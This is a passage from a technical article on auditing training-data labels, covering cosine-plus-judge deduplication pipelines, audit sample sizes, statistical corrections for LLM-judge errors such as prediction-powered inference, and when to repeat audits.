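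An audit of mathematics data gives better evidence on that step. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared 1.67 million training problems with six benchmarks. A cosine cutoff of 0.80, combined with a word-overlap rule, would remove 16,067 problems, while a policy based mainly on a judge's verdicts would remove 1,314. Reviewers examined 80 problems with at least one possible match. The cosine policy removed 59 of them, 52 wrongly, while the judge-based policy removed six, with no confirmed mistakes and one unclear case.

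Six removals are weak evidence, but the judge-based policy also did well on a larger sample of pairs. On three datasets held out from tuning, its precision was 98 percent, or 94 percent if unclear pairs count as errors. It found 98 percent of the true overlaps among the candidates. This figure excludes overlaps that never became candidates.

Xin also reports that no cosine cutoff from 0.80 to 0.98 reached the target of 90 percent precision on the tuning data. This was almost inevitable because every cosine policy included the word-overlap rule, which made so many mistakes that even a perfect cosine score would have left precision at about 45 percent. The result at 0.80 is still informative because the cosine part produced over 90 percent of the wrong matches at that cutoff.

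### A million pairs from start to finish

Suppose a team has a million pairs of prompts, of which 20,000 are true duplicates. The following error rates are invented:

- The cosine filter passes 95 percent of the duplicates and 10 percent of the other pairs.
- The rules accept 3,000 exact copies. They reject 28,000 non-duplicates for differing numbers, along with 160 real duplicates.
- The judge accepts 95 percent of the duplicates it sees and 1 percent of the other pairs.

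| Step | Duplicates | Other pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pass the cosine filter | 19,000 | 98,000 | 117,000 |
| Go to the judge after the rules | 15,840 | 70,000 | 85,840 |
| Accepted by the judge | 15,048 | 700 | 15,748 |
| Labeled as duplicates, including exact copies | 18,048 | 700 | 18,748 |

The team saves 914,160 judge calls. At $3,800 per million calls, the higher price in the previous section, the judge costs about $326 instead of $3,800.

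About 96.3 percent of the final duplicate labels are correct. If the team had labeled every pair above the cosine cutoff as a duplicate, only 16 percent of those labels would have been correct. The pipeline still misses 1,952 duplicates. The cosine filter removes 1,000 of them, the rules remove 160 and the judge rejects 792, so a perfect judge would recover only those 792.

### How many labels to check

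People should review the disputed pairs and, separately, a random sample. Disputed pairs are harder than average, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate for the rest.

If a labeler has an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in n random labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

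A team that checks 300 labels and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 1.0 percent. In the reliability check by Yang and colleagues, people had rejected only 80 of the 200 answers, so by the same formula, zero wrong acceptances is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 percent among rejected answers.

In the million-pair example, 3.7 percent of the duplicate labels are wrong, so a random sample of 300 duplicate labels should contain about 11 errors. Finding exactly 11 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 6.5 percent for the error rate.

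The pairs rejected by the cosine filter need their own sample, and 300 is too few here. Only 1,000 of those 883,000 pairs are duplicates, so a random sample of 300 would contain none about 70 percent of the time. Finding none would limit the rate of missed duplicates only to 1 percent, which still allows more than 8,000 of them. Sampling by similarity is better. If 800 of the missed duplicates are among the 40,000 pairs just below the cutoff, a sample of 300 pairs from that band should include about six.

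These calculations require a sample size fixed in advance. A team that checks the result after every label and stops when it looks good will be overconfident. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that a team can stop at any time. It predicts where labels are likely to be wrong, checks more labels there, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On 33,403 wildlife records, it needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate within 2 percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021.

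### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A team may also want to know how common a label really is, such as the share of duplicates in a new dataset. The share that a judge reports is biased unless its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from medical testing:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

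Here p is the share of pairs the judge accepts, and θ is the estimated true share. The sensitivity q₁ is the judge's recall, and the specificity q₀ is the share of non-matches it rejects. If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 48 percent of pairs, the corrected share is (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60 = 30 percent.

People have to label some pairs to measure q₀ and q₁, and small errors in these figures grow when the formula divides by a small number. With 100 labeled matches and 100 labeled non-matches, the estimate of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If people instead labeled 200 random pairs and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 6 points.

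A better judge reverses this comparison. In the million-pair example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, and 18.5 percent of the pairs it checks are duplicates. The same 200 labels give a margin of about 2 points with the judge and 5 without it. But collecting 100 known duplicates would require screening over 500 random pairs.

Judges this good may be uncommon. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of a judge and a model on multiple-choice questions. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of them, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, yet correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

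Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a judge with a small human sample. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's average on the full dataset. Suppose a judge accepts 20 percent of all pairs. In a random sample of 300 it accepts 63 and people accept 54, a difference of 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 17 percent. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ for how much to rely on the judge:

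θ = (human average in the sample) + λ × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average in the sample)

With λ = 1 this gives 18 + (20 − 21) = 17 percent again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction based on sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if matches are more common in the human sample than in the full data. Both are right under their own assumptions. A team that can draw a fresh random sample should use prediction-powered inference. The older correction suits a team that has to reuse labels from a dataset with a different share of matches, provided the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both datasets.

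These corrections are needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that tests on uncorrected judge scores can report differences that don't exist, even when agreement is almost perfect. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. But the corrections fix only an average, not individual labels. In the million-pair example, the judge's 792 wrong rejections and 700 wrong acceptances nearly cancel out, so its reported share is almost exactly right even though 1,492 labels are wrong.

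### Sampling negation and measuring agreement

A random sample contains few rare cases. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that finding 500 examples of a group that makes up 2 percent of the data may require screening 25,000 records. The negation rule has already screened for pairs with an explicit cue.

Suppose it flagged 4,000 of the 85,840 pairs that went to the judge. A random 300 would include only about 14 of them, so the team draws 300 flagged and 300 unflagged pairs instead. If people find 30 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, the error rates are 10 and 1.3 percent. The overall rate has to reflect the sizes of the groups:

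(4,000 × 30/300 + 81,840 × 4/300) / 85,840 = 1.7 percent

Simply pooling the 600 labels would give 5.7 percent. An auditor can divide the flagged sample further by type of negation. Yoon and colleagues validated their judge on 240 examples, ten for each combination of six benchmarks and four forms of negation.

Two people should label each sampled pair independently, without seeing the cosine score or the existing label. Xin's reviewers worked this way and agreed on 89.4 percent of 594 pairs, and a third pass settled the rest. Raw agreement can be misleading when matches are rare. Two reviewers who each said "match" at random 5 percent of the time would agree on 90.5 percent of pairs, so a team should also report Cohen's κ. If careful reviewers often disagree about a kind of pair, the labeling instructions probably need a clearer definition of a match.

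### When to repeat the audit

A new encoder needs a new cutoff, so the team has to measure the first stage's recall again. A new data source can also change how well the other stages perform. In Xin's audit, the same word-overlap rule had 18 percent precision on one group of datasets and 70 percent on another.

The judge also needs a new audit if it labels responses from a new policy model (the model being trained). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 means no information. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

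Training can have a similar effect on a single model. In the sample that Yang and colleagues checked, people accepted 56 of 100 answers before training and 64 after, a gain of 8 points. The judge accepted 45 before and 59 after, a gain of 14. The judge's sensitivity rose from 80 to 92 percent, perhaps because the trained model gave clearer answers. With samples this small, that rise could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to audit again during training.

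### Training on both sets of labels

An audit counts wrong labels but doesn't measure how much they affect the trained model. A team can measure this by training the same starting model twice, on the same examples and with the same settings, once with the cosine labels and once with the checked ones. Ideally, the team repeats both runs with several random seeds. Neither labeler should grade the results.

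Yang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for rewards, but not with cosine similarity. They rewarded one version of each model for matching the reference answer exactly and the other for giving answers the judge marked correct. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Model | Before training (%) | Exact-match reward (%) | Judge reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 32.1 | 46.4 |
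| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 24.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

The exact-match reward rejects correct answers that are worded differently, which left the models with little to learn from. The judge that supplied the reward also graded this test, so part of its reward's advantage may come from answers that are easier for it to recognize. Correcting Llama's scores with the sensitivities from the human check leaves about 13 points of its 16-point gain, though this correction is rough because the check combined two models and two datasets.

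The difference between cosine labels and checked labels may be much smaller. If the two sets disagree on only 1 percent of examples, the models trained on them will probably have similar overall benchmark scores. The team should then also test both models on the kinds of cases where the labels differ, such as negated instructions or changed quantities.
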